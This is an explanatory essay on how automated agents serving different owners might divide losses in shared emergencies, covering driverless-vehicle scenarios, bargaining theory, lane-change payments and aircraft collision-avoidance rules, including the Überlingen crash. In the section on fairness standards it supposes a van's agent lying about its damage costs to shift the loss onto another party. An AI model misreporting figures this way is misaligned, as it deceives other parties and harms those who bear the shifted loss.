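# How AI agents serving different principals should resolve shared emergencies

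## What a shared emergency is and who the parties are

A shared emergency is an imminent loss to two or more parties, each with an automated system acting for it. The size and division of the loss depend on what those systems do together, and there is no time to consult the people they work for. Human drivers, pilots and ship's officers have long faced such emergencies, and rules of the road, radio calls and courts developed in response. Automated systems now make some of these choices within seconds, often for competing companies. The problem is how they should decide which party bears the loss.

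The following example uses invented figures to illustrate a real kind of problem. Two driverless vehicles are approaching each other on a mountain road, a freight company's van going uphill and a robotaxi company's taxi coming down. Both are empty of people. Rocks fall between them and leave a gap one vehicle wide, and both vehicles are too close to stop before reaching it. If one steers into the ditch, the other can use the gap. The ditch would do $6,000 of damage to the van or $10,000 to the taxi, which sits lower and carries more sensors. If both go for the gap, they collide head-on, costing the freight company $24,000 and the taxi company $48,000. If both take the ditch, both are damaged and neither uses the gap. If both brake as hard as possible, they scrape into each other at low speed, with $9,000 of damage to each.

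### Agents and principals

The two companies here are the principals. A principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), a proposed protocol for agents with different owners, adds that the agent is accountable to its principal. An agent is any automated system that chooses actions for a principal, from a collision-avoidance computer to a language model. Some current usage is narrower. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) use "agent" to mean a language model with its own tools, documents and credentials, which would exclude most automated steering systems.

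Real emergencies can involve more parties than two companies with empty vehicles. An agent driving a taxi with a passenger answers to both the company and the passenger, and the company can insure against damage to the taxi more easily than the passenger can insure against injury. There may also be someone nearby who has no agent. *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (Nyholm and Smids, 2016) describes a car that can save its five passengers from an oncoming truck only by swerving into an elderly pedestrian. Fairness between principals is only part of what makes a decision right, because two agents could similarly strike a bargain that is fair to both principals but puts the whole loss on a cyclist.

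Machines with different owners already get in each other's way. In October 2026, a Waymo (Alphabet's robotaxi), a Zoox (Amazon's) and a Tesla Cybercab met between rows of parked cars on a narrow street in Austin, Texas, and none could get through. The Chinese technology site 快科技 reported in *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026) that the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab reversed and advanced several times to no effect, and that the three fleets cannot communicate with each other. Herger (2026) remarks in *First Robotaxi Triell* that developers trained these cars to cope with erratic humans, and other robotaxis are erratic in a different way. About a week later, a passenger photographed a Cybercab stuck between two Waymos, one of which had turned into the wrong lane. Alvarez (2026) adds in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*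 that Tesla's registered robotaxis in Texas had just passed 1,000, so such meetings will probably become more common.

Those incidents were standoffs that wasted time. An incident in February 2026 came closer to an emergency. Benzinga's *Tesla Driverless Robotaxi Avoids Collision With Waymo* reports, based on a passenger's video and post, that a driverless Tesla avoided a Waymo that appeared to cross the yellow lines. Shekkizhar and colleagues note that personal software agents are also starting to deal with agents that act for other people and firms, for instance when a buyer's agent haggles with a seller's.

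### What sets a shared emergency apart

A shared emergency must meet four conditions: a loss is imminent; its size depends on what both agents do, so neither can secure a good result alone; nobody can ask the principals; and someone must lose something even if everything goes well.

Lack of time makes disputes between the agents harder to settle. Qian and colleagues point out that when one principal owns all the agents, it can settle any dispute itself. Several principals must agree, follow a policy they fixed beforehand, or go to an arbiter they all accept. The researchers' protocol keeps a human available at every stage, and if nobody resolves a conflict before a timeout, it freezes the disputed material so that no agent can change it. In their test, three agents reviewing code finished in 27 seconds instead of 132. That is still far too slow for a van two seconds from a rockfall, and freezing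 the disputed material would not help because the vehicles would keep moving.

Handing control back to a person fails for the same reason, as people take too long to switch their attention, Nyholm and Smids argue. The remaining option is a protocol, a set of rules fixed beforehand for what the agents send each other, how they decide and what each then does. Road vehicles would send these messages by radio, which is called V2V when it links only vehicles and V2X when it also reaches traffic lights, pedestrians' phones or anything else on or near the road. A protocol needs a tie-break, which is a rule that picks one party when nothing else distinguishes them, and a fallback, which is what each agent does if messages fail or time runs out. On the mountain road, braking hard would be an obvious fallback.

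The mountain road differs from a trolley problem, though many people would call it one, because two parties can act instead of one. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) sets out the best-known version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to hit five people and a bystander can pull a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. On the mountain road, exactly one of the two parties should act. If both act, the result is wasteful, and if neither does, it is a disaster.

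The timing also differs, because the bystander decides on the spot, whereas Nyholm and Smids stress that groups of people settle a car's response at the planning stage and the car merely carries it out. With two owners there are two such groups, and each may plan its own car's response without knowing what the other has planned. Real crashes also involve uncertainty and blame. Nyholm reports that the philosophers Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm think people who created a danger may be more liable to bear it. If the taxi had been speeding, many people would want it to go into the ditch, regardless of the repair costs.

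The trolley literature is still relevant to who bears the loss. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) describes one kind of dilemma as a choice about how to distribute harms, or risks of harm, among people whose interests conflict. That description fits the two owners well enough.

Some philosophers doubt that cars will ever face such choices. In Nyholm's summary, Rebecca Davnall holds that when a working car cannot avoid a crash, braking hard is always safer than veering, and Johannes Himmelreich holds that a car going too fast to avoid a crash has no time for a meaningful choice. Keeling replies that the cases are idealisations, like the ideal gas law, and help people work out their priorities even if they never happen on a road. Davnall may well be right about most road accidents, in which case the option of veering into a ditch with little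 damage is the least realistic part of the example. Her argument does not apply to aircraft, because they cannot brake to a stop in the air.

If one company owned both vehicles, it would put the van in the ditch and pay $6,000, with no other party to treat fairly. An ordinary negotiation has two sides with separate interests. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) starts from the premise that an agent must put its principal first and cooperate only when both sides gain, which is a simple form of the duty of loyalty. This works tolerably well for a sale because the disagreement outcome, which is what happens to each party if the agents fail to agree, is harmless. The buyer and seller keep what they had. On the mountain road, the disagreement outcome is a loss of $24,000 for one side and $48,000 for the other. An agent built to hold out will get its way if the other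 agent is careful, but they will wreck both vehicles if the other is also built to hold out.

### Coordination and distribution

The vehicles have a coordination problem, because they must not choose clashing actions, and a distribution problem, because someone must pay for putting the van in the ditch. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes a similar distinction between miscoordination and conflict. Miscoordination is when agents with the same goal fail to fit their actions together. Conflict is any outcome among agents with partly different interests that could be better for one without being worse for another. The low-speed scrape counts as conflict by this definition, although nobody fought, because both owners would prefer the van in the ditch to a scrape that costs them $9,000 each.

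Coordination can fail even when the parties don't disagree about who should bear the loss. The same researchers fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an old language model, on different driving customs. One learned the American practice of pulling right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian practice of pulling left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. Newer models are far more capable, but capability alone is not enough for an agent to know which side the other prefers, and there may be no time to ask.

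When agents want exactly the same thing, they can coordinate just by talking. One announces its move, the others adjust, and none gains by lying. Talking is no longer enough when going into the ditch costs money. Suppose the van's agent announces first that it is taking the gap. The taxi's agent gives way, which prevents the crash, but the taxi company loses $10,000 because the van had the faster radio. Any method of coordinating here also determines who bears the loss, even if its designers never considered fairness.

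*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses two autonomous cars on one road as an example of agents with nearly identical goals, since each would lose far more in a collision than it could gain by pushing ahead. The two owners on the mountain road do both want to avoid a crash, because each would lose at least four times as much in one as by going into its own ditch. But they may still disagree about which of them should take the ditch, and the more both fear the crash, the more a stubborn agent can extract from the other.

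### What counts as a loss

The $6,000 of damage to the van is an avoidance cost, which is what a party gives up to prevent the worse outcome. Avoidance costs can be as small as some fuel or a two-minute delay. Residual harm is the damage or injury that remains after the best available joint action. If a loose rock cracks the taxi's windscreen in the gap, and no better pair of moves would have prevented it, the crack is residual harm.

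Compensation is payment, during or after the emergency, from those spared to those who bore the loss. For example, the taxi company might send the freight company $3,000. This redistributes the loss without reducing it, while a bad choice of manoeuvre increases the total. So if both sides can count on compensation, the agents can pick the manoeuvre that does the least damage and leave the companies to settle who pays. If they can't, choosing which vehicle goes into the ditch also decides who pays. Compensation is a weaker answer when there are passengers, because money makes up for a damaged van much better than for an injured person.

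### Standards of fairness

There are at least five candidate standards for who should bear the loss, and on the mountain road they give five different answers:

- Least total harm: the agents choose the smallest combined loss, so the van takes the ditch and the freight company is out $6,000.
- Equal loss: both principals end up equally badly off, which means $3,000 each if the taxi company compensates the freight company, and the $9,000 scrape for each if it does not.
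- Equal chance: a fair coin decides which vehicle takes the ditch.
- Priority by rule: a rule known beforehand decides, and if climbing vehicles go first, the taxi takes the ditch and its owner loses $10,000.
- Loss in proportion to what was at stake: the crash would have cost the taxi company twice as much, so with the van in the ditch it bears $4,000 of the damage and the freight company $2,000.

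Bargaining theory offers more exact candidates, called bargaining solutions. These are formulas that pick one division from all the feasible ones, given the disagreement outcome.

*Dual manipulation of individuals by non-invasive intelligent technologies and its risk governance* lists other rules from debates about single cars, including protecting the occupants first and protecting outsiders first. Neither rule works when two vehicles both follow it. If both put their own occupants first, they both take the gap and crash, and if both put outsiders first, they both end up in the ditch.

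Choosing the least total harm is sensible when both vehicles have the same owner, but with two owners it depends on honest figures. The van's agent could falsely claim that the ditch would cost it $12,000, and the taxi would then take the ditch. Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded more than 2,500 runs of language-model agents working for different principals and found no case in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim.

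Vehicles with fair-minded owners can also crash because the owners chose different standards. Suppose the freight company programs its van to follow the uphill rule, and the taxi company programs its taxi to minimise total harm. The van's agent concludes that the taxi should take the ditch, the taxi's agent concludes that the van should, and both drive into the gap. The crash costs $72,000. The loss would have been $10,000 if both had followed the uphill rule, or $6,000 if both had minimised total harm.

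People who agree on equality can still disagree about when to judge it. Before the coin lands, the two owners have the same chance of losing. Afterwards, one of them bears the whole loss. Fairness ex ante means equal chances before the event, and fairness ex post means equal results after it.

Even the ex ante view leaves open whether to equalise the chances of taking the ditch or the expected losses. A fair coin gives the freight company an expected loss of $3,000 and the taxi company one of $5,000, because the taxi's ditch costs more. To equalise expected losses, the van must take the ditch with a probability p such that 6,000p = 10,000(1 − p). Then p is five eighths, and each company expects to lose $3,750. The total expected loss is $7,500, which is $1,500 more than if the van always took the ditch.

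The difference between a fair chance and a fair result matters more to a principal that faces few emergencies. Over hundreds of emergencies, a large fleet's results will come close to its chances. A family with one car may face only one, and if it loses, having had a fair chance is little comfort. Fixed rules have a similar weakness. The rule that vehicles going downhill yield to those going uphill is fair to owners who climb as often as they descend, but a quarry whose loaded trucks always travel downhill would lose every time.

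On the mountain road, the loser of the coin toss would do worse by cheating. If the taxi has lost the toss and the van is already heading for the gap, the taxi's owner loses $10,000 if the taxi obeys and $48,000 if it does not. Each agent therefore has reason to follow the toss as long as it believes the other will. A promise of compensation is harder to enforce because payment comes due after the danger is over. By then the side that got the gap no longer risks ending up in the ditch, and only the threat of a court gives it a reason to pay.

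## How bargaining theory would divide one loss

Bargaining theory, a part of game theory, studies how parties might split the benefit of an agreement that each could refuse. Its answers are easier to compare in a simpler emergency than the mountain road. Two driverless lorries, A and B, belong to different firms and meet on a one-lane road. Nobody is aboard, and only property is at stake. The losses here are invented and given in thousands of dollars. If only A swerves off the road, its firm loses 60 and B's loses nothing. If only B swerves, its firm loses 80 and A's loses nothing. If both swerve, A's firm loses 60 and B's loses 80. If neither swerves, they crash and each firm loses 100.

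### Chicken

Suppose first that the lorries can't communicate. Game theorists call this game Chicken, after the dare in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves is the chicken. It has two stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own move. Either A swerves and B stays, or the reverse. Each firm prefers that the other's lorry swerves, and without a message, a rule or a habit, the agents can't know which outcome to expect.

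There is also an equilibrium in which both agents choose at random. An agent will randomise only if its two moves cost the same on average. Swerving costs A 60 for certain, and staying costs it 100 times the chance that B stays, so B must stay with probability 0.6. By the same reasoning, A must stay with probability 0.8, since swerving costs B 80. They then crash in 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of meetings, and in another 8% both swerve when one swerve would have been enough. The expected losses are 60 for A and 80 for B, the same as if both swerved every time. The more expensive swerve also happens more often, because each agent's odds depend on the other firm's costs and not on its own. B swerves alone in 32% of meetings and A in only 12%.

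### A shared signal

The agents can avoid a crash by following a signal they both see. Suppose they watch the same random draw, and have agreed that one result means A swerves and the other means B does. As with the coin toss on the mountain road, the lorry picked to swerve would lose more by driving on, and the other has no reason to swerve. Traffic lights work in much the same way. Aumann (1987) analyses such arrangements in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*. In a correlated equilibrium, a random draw determines a suggested move for each player, and no player can gain by departing from its suggestion as long as the others follow theirs.

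The suggestions can also be private. In Aumann's version of Chicken, which has payoffs instead of losses, both players do well if both give way. A device that gives each player only its own suggested move earns them an average of 5 each, compared with 4.5 from a public coin toss. Private suggestions wouldn't help the lorries, because if both swerved, one of them would take a loss unnecessarily.

The draw is equally stable whatever its odds, so one that always picks A is as stable as a fair coin. The draw therefore solves the coordination problem but leaves the distribution problem open. Let p be the probability that A swerves. A's expected loss is then 60p and B's is 80(1 − p).

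### Choosing the odds

The simplest rule, which economists call the utilitarian rule, is to minimise the total loss. That loss is 60p + 80(1 − p) = 80 − 20p, which is smallest when p = 1, so A swerves every time. Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, a survey of the field, that this rule ignores what would happen without an agreement. It can therefore leave a party worse off than if there were no deal. A still prefers losing 60 to losing 100, but if a crash cost A only 50, its firm would be better off refusing. A more obvious objection is that A's firm pays in every meeting just because its lorry is cheaper to put in the ditch.

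The other rules are based on how much each side gains by avoiding the disagreement outcome, which here is a crash that costs each firm 100. A gains 100 − 60p, and B gains 100 − 80(1 − p), or 20 + 80p.

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, showed that under certain assumptions the two sides should maximise the product of their gains. For the lorries the product is (100 − 60p)(20 + 80p) = 2,000 + 6,800p − 4,800p², which peaks at p = 6,800/9,600, or about 0.708. A's expected loss is then 42.5 and B's is 23.3, and a small change in p would raise one side's gain by the same percentage as it would lower the other's. A lottery fits the theory well, since Nash allowed that a fair bargain might be to let chance decide who gains.

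The product follows from four conditions, or axioms, that Nash thought a solution should meet. He proved that no other rule meets all of them. Kıbrıs gives them these names:

- Pareto optimality: no other feasible agreement is better for one side without being worse for the other.
- Symmetry: two sides in identical positions get identical results.
- Scale invariance: changing the units for one side's outcomes makes no difference to the agreement.
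- Contraction independence: if some options turn out to be unavailable but the agreed one is still there, the agreement stands.

Contraction independence has drawn the most criticism. Suppose a road authority bans any lottery that sends A off the road more than 71% of the time. The ban removes the options B likes best and none that A likes. Nash's solution still sends A off the road 70.8% of the time. B now gets almost the best deal still available, although one would expect the ban to help A. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, recalls that Luce and Raiffa made this kind of complaint in 1957 and that Nash had some misgivings too. *Bargaining and Justice* (1985) also argues against the axiom while discussing what bargaining theory can contribute to principles of justice.

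*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) proposes giving both sides the same fraction of their best possible gain, which is the most a side could get in any deal the other would still accept. A's best possible gain is 100, at p = 0, and B's is also 100, at p = 1. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution therefore sets 100 − 60p = 20 + 80p, so p is 80/140, or about 0.571, and both firms expect to lose 34.3. The solution replaces Nash's contraction independence axiom with individual monotonicity, which requires that a party not end up worse off when new options appear and the other side's best possible gain stays the same.

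Under the road authority's ban, B's best gain falls to about 77, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution drops to 0.45. That helps A, but this solution is also open to an objection. The ban changed the result even though it removed only lotteries above 0.71, which the solution would not have picked anyway. Neither side expects to get its best deal, and it's not obvious why those deals should matter so much.

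Ehud Kalai's 1977 egalitarian solution gives both sides the same gain over the disagreement outcome. For the lorries this is also 0.571, because their best possible gains are equal. Kıbrıs shows that the solution satisfies a stronger form of monotonicity, in which no party loses when new options appear. But it is not scale invariant, so someone has to decide what counts as an equal gain, which is easy enough for repair bills but hard for almost everything else.

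All these rules depend only on the outcomes and what they are worth to each side, so blame does not affect the division. Economists call this feature welfarism, and Kıbrıs notes that critics have objected to it.

### Payment instead of a lottery

In a lottery, B's firm can share the burden only by sometimes putting its own lorry off the road, which costs 80 instead of 60. A payment avoids that extra loss. If A always swerves, the firms lose 60 in total, which is 140 less than in a crash. Nash found that when bargainers can pay each other, and money's value to each is roughly proportional to the amount, they should gain equally. Each firm should therefore gain 70, so B's firm pays A's firm 30. Each then loses 30, compared with an expected 34.3 under the 0.571 lottery. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal-gains solutions lead to the same payment.

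B's firm would prefer some lotteries to this payment. Under Nash's lottery, for example, its expected loss is only 23.3, less than the 30 it would pay. But a payment of 20 would be better for both firms than Nash's lottery, since A's firm would lose 40 instead of 42.5 and B's would lose 20 instead of 23.3. Some payment would also be better for both than any other lottery in which B sometimes swerves, because the total loss is larger when B swerves and the firms could divide the savings from having A swerve instead. Payment also removes luck from the result, provided that a contract or the law makes B's firm pay.

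### Armouring one lorry

Now suppose B's firm armours its lorry so that a crash costs it 60 instead of 100. Swerving still costs B 80, and A's costs are unchanged. B's gain from an agreement is now 60 − 80(1 − p), or 80p − 20. B's firm would reject any lottery that gives A less than a one-in-four chance of swerving, because a crash would cost it less. This cuts A's best possible gain from 100 to 85. B's best possible gain falls to 60, because it now loses less in a crash.

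| Rule | p before armour | Expected losses of A and B | p after armour | Expected losses of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least total loss | 1 | 60 and 0 | 1 | 60 and 0 |
| Nash | 0.708 | 42.5 and 23.3 | 0.958 | 57.5 and 3.3 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.571 | 34.3 and 34.3 | 0.740 | 44.4 and 20.8 |
| Equal gains | 0.571 | 34.3 and 34.3 | 0.857 | 51.4 and 11.4 |
| Equal expected loss | 0.571 | 34.3 and 34.3 | 0.571 | 34.3 and 34.3 |
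| A swerves and B pays | 1 | 30 and 30 | 1 | 50 and 10 |

The armour helps B's firm under every rule that depends on the disagreement outcome. No row of the table contains a crash, so the armour never protects the lorry. It only reduces what B would lose by refusing to agree. With payment, B's firm gains 20 per meeting from this, all of it from A's firm. If A's firm responded with its own armour, so that a crash cost A 60 as well, the payment would return to 30 and both firms would have bought armour without gaining from it.

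The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves least, but in this case it violates the Suppes–Sen principle, a fairness test that rules out an outcome if another would be better for both sides after they swapped places. *Fair Bargains*, a paper on bargaining and distributive justice, finds that the solution does not always satisfy this principle. Here the solution is p = 0.740, where A gains 55.6 and B gains 39.2. At p = 0.95, A would gain 43 and B would gain 56. The larger and smaller gains are both higher at 0.95, though the larger one goes to B instead of A. An arbitrator who didn't care which firm was which would therefore choose 0.95 over 0.740.

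Should a party get better terms because it can survive a crash? Kıbrıs writes that a bargaining solution can be read either as a description of what negotiators will settle on or as advice from an arbitrator. As a description, the shift in B's favour is hard to fault. B's firm has less to fear from a refusal, so it will hold out for more, and an agent that puts its principal first will use that advantage. In *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) write that their theory, which is meant for prediction, has only "peripheral relevance" to what a just agreement is.

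The shift is much less attractive as advice. B's firm may deserve something for building a sturdy lorry, but A's firm is paying for that sturdiness without benefiting from it. On a road with mixed traffic, the same calculation would favour heavy lorries over small cars, and small cars over motorcycles.

One reply is to measure gains from a neutral reference point, such as a standard crash with a loss of 100 for each side, whatever the actual lorries are like. Armour would then make no difference, and Nash's solution would stay at 0.708. But someone has to pick the reference point. If the reference point were both lorries swerving, A's gain would be 60 − 60p and B's would be 80p, and Nash's solution would be a fair coin toss.

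Another reply is to equalise expected losses and ignore the crash. Setting 60p = 80(1 − p) gives 0.571, however large the loss from a crash. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, discusses an equal-loss solution that measures each side's sacrifice from its best acceptable deal. This also gives 0.571 before the armour, but 0.679 afterwards, because A's best acceptable deal then has an expected loss of 15. The armour therefore still affects the result under this definition.

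Both replies have an enforcement problem. Once B has armour, the game is no longer Chicken. B loses 80 by swerving and at most 60 by staying, so its agent never has a reason to swerve, even when the draw picks it. Under equal expected loss, the draw would pick B 43% of the time. Such a lottery works only if B's firm has bound its agent to obey the draw. Payment is easier to enforce because only A has to swerve, and A would still rather lose 60 than 100.

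A's position may be worse than the table suggests. If its agent is sure that B will stay, its best move is to swerve and lose 60, whether or not anyone pays. A's threat to crash helps it only if its firm has committed the agent to carry it out. Binmore and colleagues describe a later model of Nash's in which both sides begin by making binding threats, which set the disagreement outcome. With payment allowed, each lorry firm in that model would threaten to stay on course. The researchers doubt that people can often make such commitments, but think they would matter enormously where they were possible. Firms that write their lorries' software months in advance may find it easier to commit than people do, which is a reason to worry about letting firms choose the threats.

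### Offers against the clock

The solutions so far specify a result but not how the agents would reach it. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled the haggling. One side makes an offer, and the other either accepts it or, after a delay, makes a counter-offer, with no limit on the number of rounds. Both sides prefer to get a given share sooner, and neither believes a threat that the other would be foolish to carry out. Under fairly mild conditions, there is exactly one equilibrium, in which the first offer is just good enough for the other side to accept at once.

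Binmore and colleagues explain that the more patient side gets more in this model. If both sides discount delay at the same rate and offers follow each other quickly, they split the benefit about equally. If each round of delay instead has a fixed cost, the side with the lower cost gets nearly everything, even if the difference is tiny. For example, if A were carrying fish that spoiled slightly faster than B's vegetables, B's firm could take almost all of the benefit.

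Ordinary impatience hardly matters over three seconds. The lorries get closer with every refusal, and eventually a refusal will leave no time for another offer. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compared two models of bargaining, one where the parties are impatient and one where talks might break down. In both, the result approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to agree becomes negligible. In the model with a risk of breakdown, the disagreement outcome is whatever follows the breakdown, which for the lorries is the crash.

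The pressure is substantial close to the crash. Suppose the lorries are the original, unarmoured ones, payment is allowed and there is 140 to share. If each refusal carries a 1% risk of a crash, the side that speaks first loses 29.6 and the other loses 30.4. If the risk is 50%, the first speaker loses 6.7 and the other loses 53.3. If there is time for only one offer, B's agent could demand that A swerve and that A's firm also pay nearly 40, and A's agent would still do better by accepting. A similar problem arises when the agents know the last moment for swerving, because whichever makes the final offer before it can issue an ultimatum. Firms that want a fair split would do better to agree on the formula beforehand, so that their agents only have to calculate the result.

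### Comparing losses between people

Adding A's loss to B's, or setting them equal, assumes that a loss of 60 means the same to both firms. Rachmilevitch sorts the solutions by whether they need this assumption. Least total loss, equal gains and equal loss all need it. Nash's solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution don't, because they are scale invariant, meaning that rescaling one firm's losses doesn't change the outcome.

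Suppose A belongs to a woman who owns a single lorry, and each dollar matters twice as much to her as it does to B's large firm. Measured in hardship, A loses 120 by swerving and 200 by crashing. Minimising total loss now always sends B off the road instead of A. Equal expected loss lowers A's chance of swerving from 0.571 to 0.4. Equal gains, although an egalitarian rule, raises that chance to 0.9 even though A's owner is poorer, because a crash would hurt her more and she therefore gains more by avoiding it. The chance stays at 0.708 under Nash's solution and 0.571 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, because neither takes her greater hardship into account.

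Rachmilevitch suggests that scale invariance can itself be a principle of justice, since your share of something should not depend on how intensely the other side wants it. This is persuasive when two people are dividing a cake, but less so when one side wants something intensely because it is poor.

The two scale-invariant solutions also depend on how much each owner fears risk. Judging by the repair bills alone, swerving for certain is as bad for A as a 60% risk of a crash. If A's owner dreads a crash so much that swerving for certain seems only as bad as a 50% risk, A's probability of swerving rises from 0.708 to 0.875 under Nash's solution and from 0.571 to 0.615 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Kıbrıs reports that under both solutions, a bargainer does better when the opponent is more afraid of risk. A nervous owner therefore has a reason to hide the fear. Comparing losses would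 be harder still with passengers aboard, because there is no agreed way to weigh one person's broken wrist against damage to another's lorry.

### Paying to change lanes

*Pay to change lanes* (Lin, Li and Jabari, 2019) applies bargaining theory to cars competing for the same gap in traffic. In its model, one car tries to move into the next lane, where a car behind it can either let it in or close the gap. The cars tell each other their speeds and what their time is worth, and one can pay the other.

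In their worked example, the car changing lanes would save 2.26 seconds, worth about 0.62 cents at $10 an hour. The car behind would save 0.34 seconds by refusing, worth about 0.23 cents at $25 an hour. The first car therefore changes lanes and pays the other 0.31 cents, which leaves both equally well off. As with the lorries, the price depends on a threat, in this case that both cars keep going and collide. The model assigns both cars the same enormous loss in a collision, so the threats cancel out and the cars split the gain equally. A car with less to lose could get a better price, as B did with its armour.

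If either car is unwilling to trade, the model uses Nash's solution without payment. The disagreement outcome is then harmless, because both cars hang back. The result is always a 50/50 lottery, however unequal the savings, as it was for the lorries when the reference point was both swerving. In the worked example, the lottery saves time worth an average of 0.43 cents in total, compared with 0.62 cents when the cars can pay.

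Lin and colleagues then simulated a two-lane road where a fifth of the cars placed a high value on time. Those cars generally paid and got through faster, while the others generally earned money and lost time. Both groups benefited overall, except in very light or completely jammed traffic. But even the cars that valued their time most saved no more than about 38% of their travel time, because the car directly in front still blocked them. The simulated cars also did worse when they lied about the value of their time, though the researchers only conjecture that this holds in general.

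The scheme is for optional lane changes, and the paper proposing it says that safety "cannot (and should not) be traded." In everyday traffic, a driver who gets a bad price loses a fraction of a cent and can wait for the next gap. Lorry A cannot wait, so in the final seconds its firm would agree to almost any price below 100.

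## Aircraft and ships: rules that settle in advance who gives way

When two airliners are about to collide, one should climb and the other descend. Their airlines hardly care which does which, so there is very little to bargain over. Aviation therefore uses a fixed rule, and so does shipping. Because neither side can make an offer under these rules, neither can issue the kind of ultimatum that threatened the lorries in their last few seconds.

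### How two airliners decide

Airliners carry a computer called TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which tells the pilots to climb or descend when a collision looks likely. It works independently of air traffic control, and the United States has required it on airliners with more than 30 seats since the end of 1993. A booklet by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains the procedure.

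Suppose two airliners from different airlines are flying straight at each other at 36,000 feet, each at 480 knots. A computer on each aircraft sends radio queries to the other's transponder, a device that replies with the aircraft's identity and altitude. The computer uses the replies to work out the distance and closing speed, then divides distance by speed to estimate the time until the aircraft are closest. At this altitude, it warns the crew about the other aircraft when 48 seconds are left, which here means a distance of 12.8 nautical miles. With 35 seconds and 9.3 miles left, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. Nearer the ground, the advisory may come with as little as 15 seconds left.

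Each computer projects the other aircraft's path and models its own aircraft climbing and descending. It assumes that its own pilots will react within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. In this example, that would move the aircraft about 700 feet before the closest point, and the system aims for at least 600 feet of separation at this altitude. The computer generally picks the direction that gives more separation, but it avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough separation otherwise. It then picks the mildest instruction that is enough.

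The computer that identifies the threat first sends the other a message that rules out one direction. If A's computer has chosen a climb, the message bars B from passing above A. B's computer checks for this message before it chooses, so it picks a descent. The computers repeat these messages every second until the advisory ends. In a few cases, B's computer can override a choice that would make the aircraft cross each other's altitude.

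Usually one computer identifies the threat slightly before the other and chooses first, so the other takes the opposite direction. If both identify it at the same moment, they may both choose to climb. They then compare the 24-bit addresses that identify their transponders, and the aircraft with the higher address reverses its choice while the other keeps its own.

The computers don't bargain, and their calculations leave out the other side's loss. A full airliner has no priority over an empty cargo plane, and an airline can't gain priority by reporting that its flight is late. The closest thing to a loss in each calculation is the disruption to the computer's own flight, which the computer is designed to limit. Airlines can also configure it not to order climbs the aircraft can't make.

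The rule can leave out losses because they are usually tiny. According to the FAA, radar data showed that 90% of conflicts needed an altitude change of less than 300 feet, although in early service pilots often moved much further. When both aircraft have TCAS II, both usually move, so the airlines share the loss. The operator of an aircraft with a transponder but no TCAS is better off, since the equipped aircraft does all the avoiding and its airline has also paid for the computer.

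### The Überlingen collision

The rule is only reliable if both crews follow it. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying passengers, many of them children, collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. Both aircraft had TCAS II. Chabert (2004), in *SIR Final Report*, a study for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, gives the timeline:

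- 21:34:49: Both aircraft are level at 36,000 feet on converging paths. The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly.
- 21:34:56: The computers issue coordinated advisories, telling the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew follows the computer and the Tupolev's crew follows the controller, so both descend.
- 21:35:03: The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev.
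- 21:35:10: The Boeing's computer tells its crew to descend faster.
- 21:35:19: The Boeing's crew reports to the controller that it is descending because of TCAS.
- 21:35:24: The Tupolev's computer tells its crew to climb faster.
- 21:35:32: The aircraft collide.

The computers had agreed on a plan that would have worked. The controller was not part of their protocol and didn't know what they had chosen, and the Tupolev's crew had opposite orders from two authorities. German investigators later found that the written guidance on TCAS was incomplete and partly contradictory. The FAA's booklet is now explicit that pilots should follow the advisory if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, and should never manoeuvre against the advisory. The same problem could arise between any two agents, because an agreement between them is not much use if someone can overrule one of them without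 the other finding out.

### Reversing an advisory

The computers might still have prevented the collision by reversing the advisories and telling the Boeing to climb once the Tupolev was clearly descending. Early versions of TCAS II didn't allow reversals between two equipped aircraft, because the designers assumed that pilots would comply. Version 7.0 did allow them, and both aircraft had it, but no reversal came. Chabert identifies three reasons why reversals came late or not at all in encounters like this:

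- Each computer assumed that its own pilots were obeying. If they were descending against a climb advisory, their computer went on predicting the separation that a climb would have produced.
- A computer could reverse from a descent to a climb only if its aircraft was at least 100 feet above the other. Two aircraft descending together from the same altitude may not be that far apart until they have passed each other.
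- Only the aircraft with the lower address could start a reversal. The other aircraft's computer could sometimes tell that a reversal was necessary, but it had to wait.

European analysts had found the problem in early 2000, more than two years before Überlingen, and that year they designed a repair that let a computer detect when its own pilots were doing the opposite of what it had advised. But this helped only if the disobedient crew's aircraft had the lower address, because only that aircraft's computer could start a reversal. Which crew disobeys has nothing to do with the addresses, so the repair could work in only half of these cases.

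The address rule was harmless when it only decided which aircraft climbed, but it became dangerous once it also determined which aircraft's information could change the plan.

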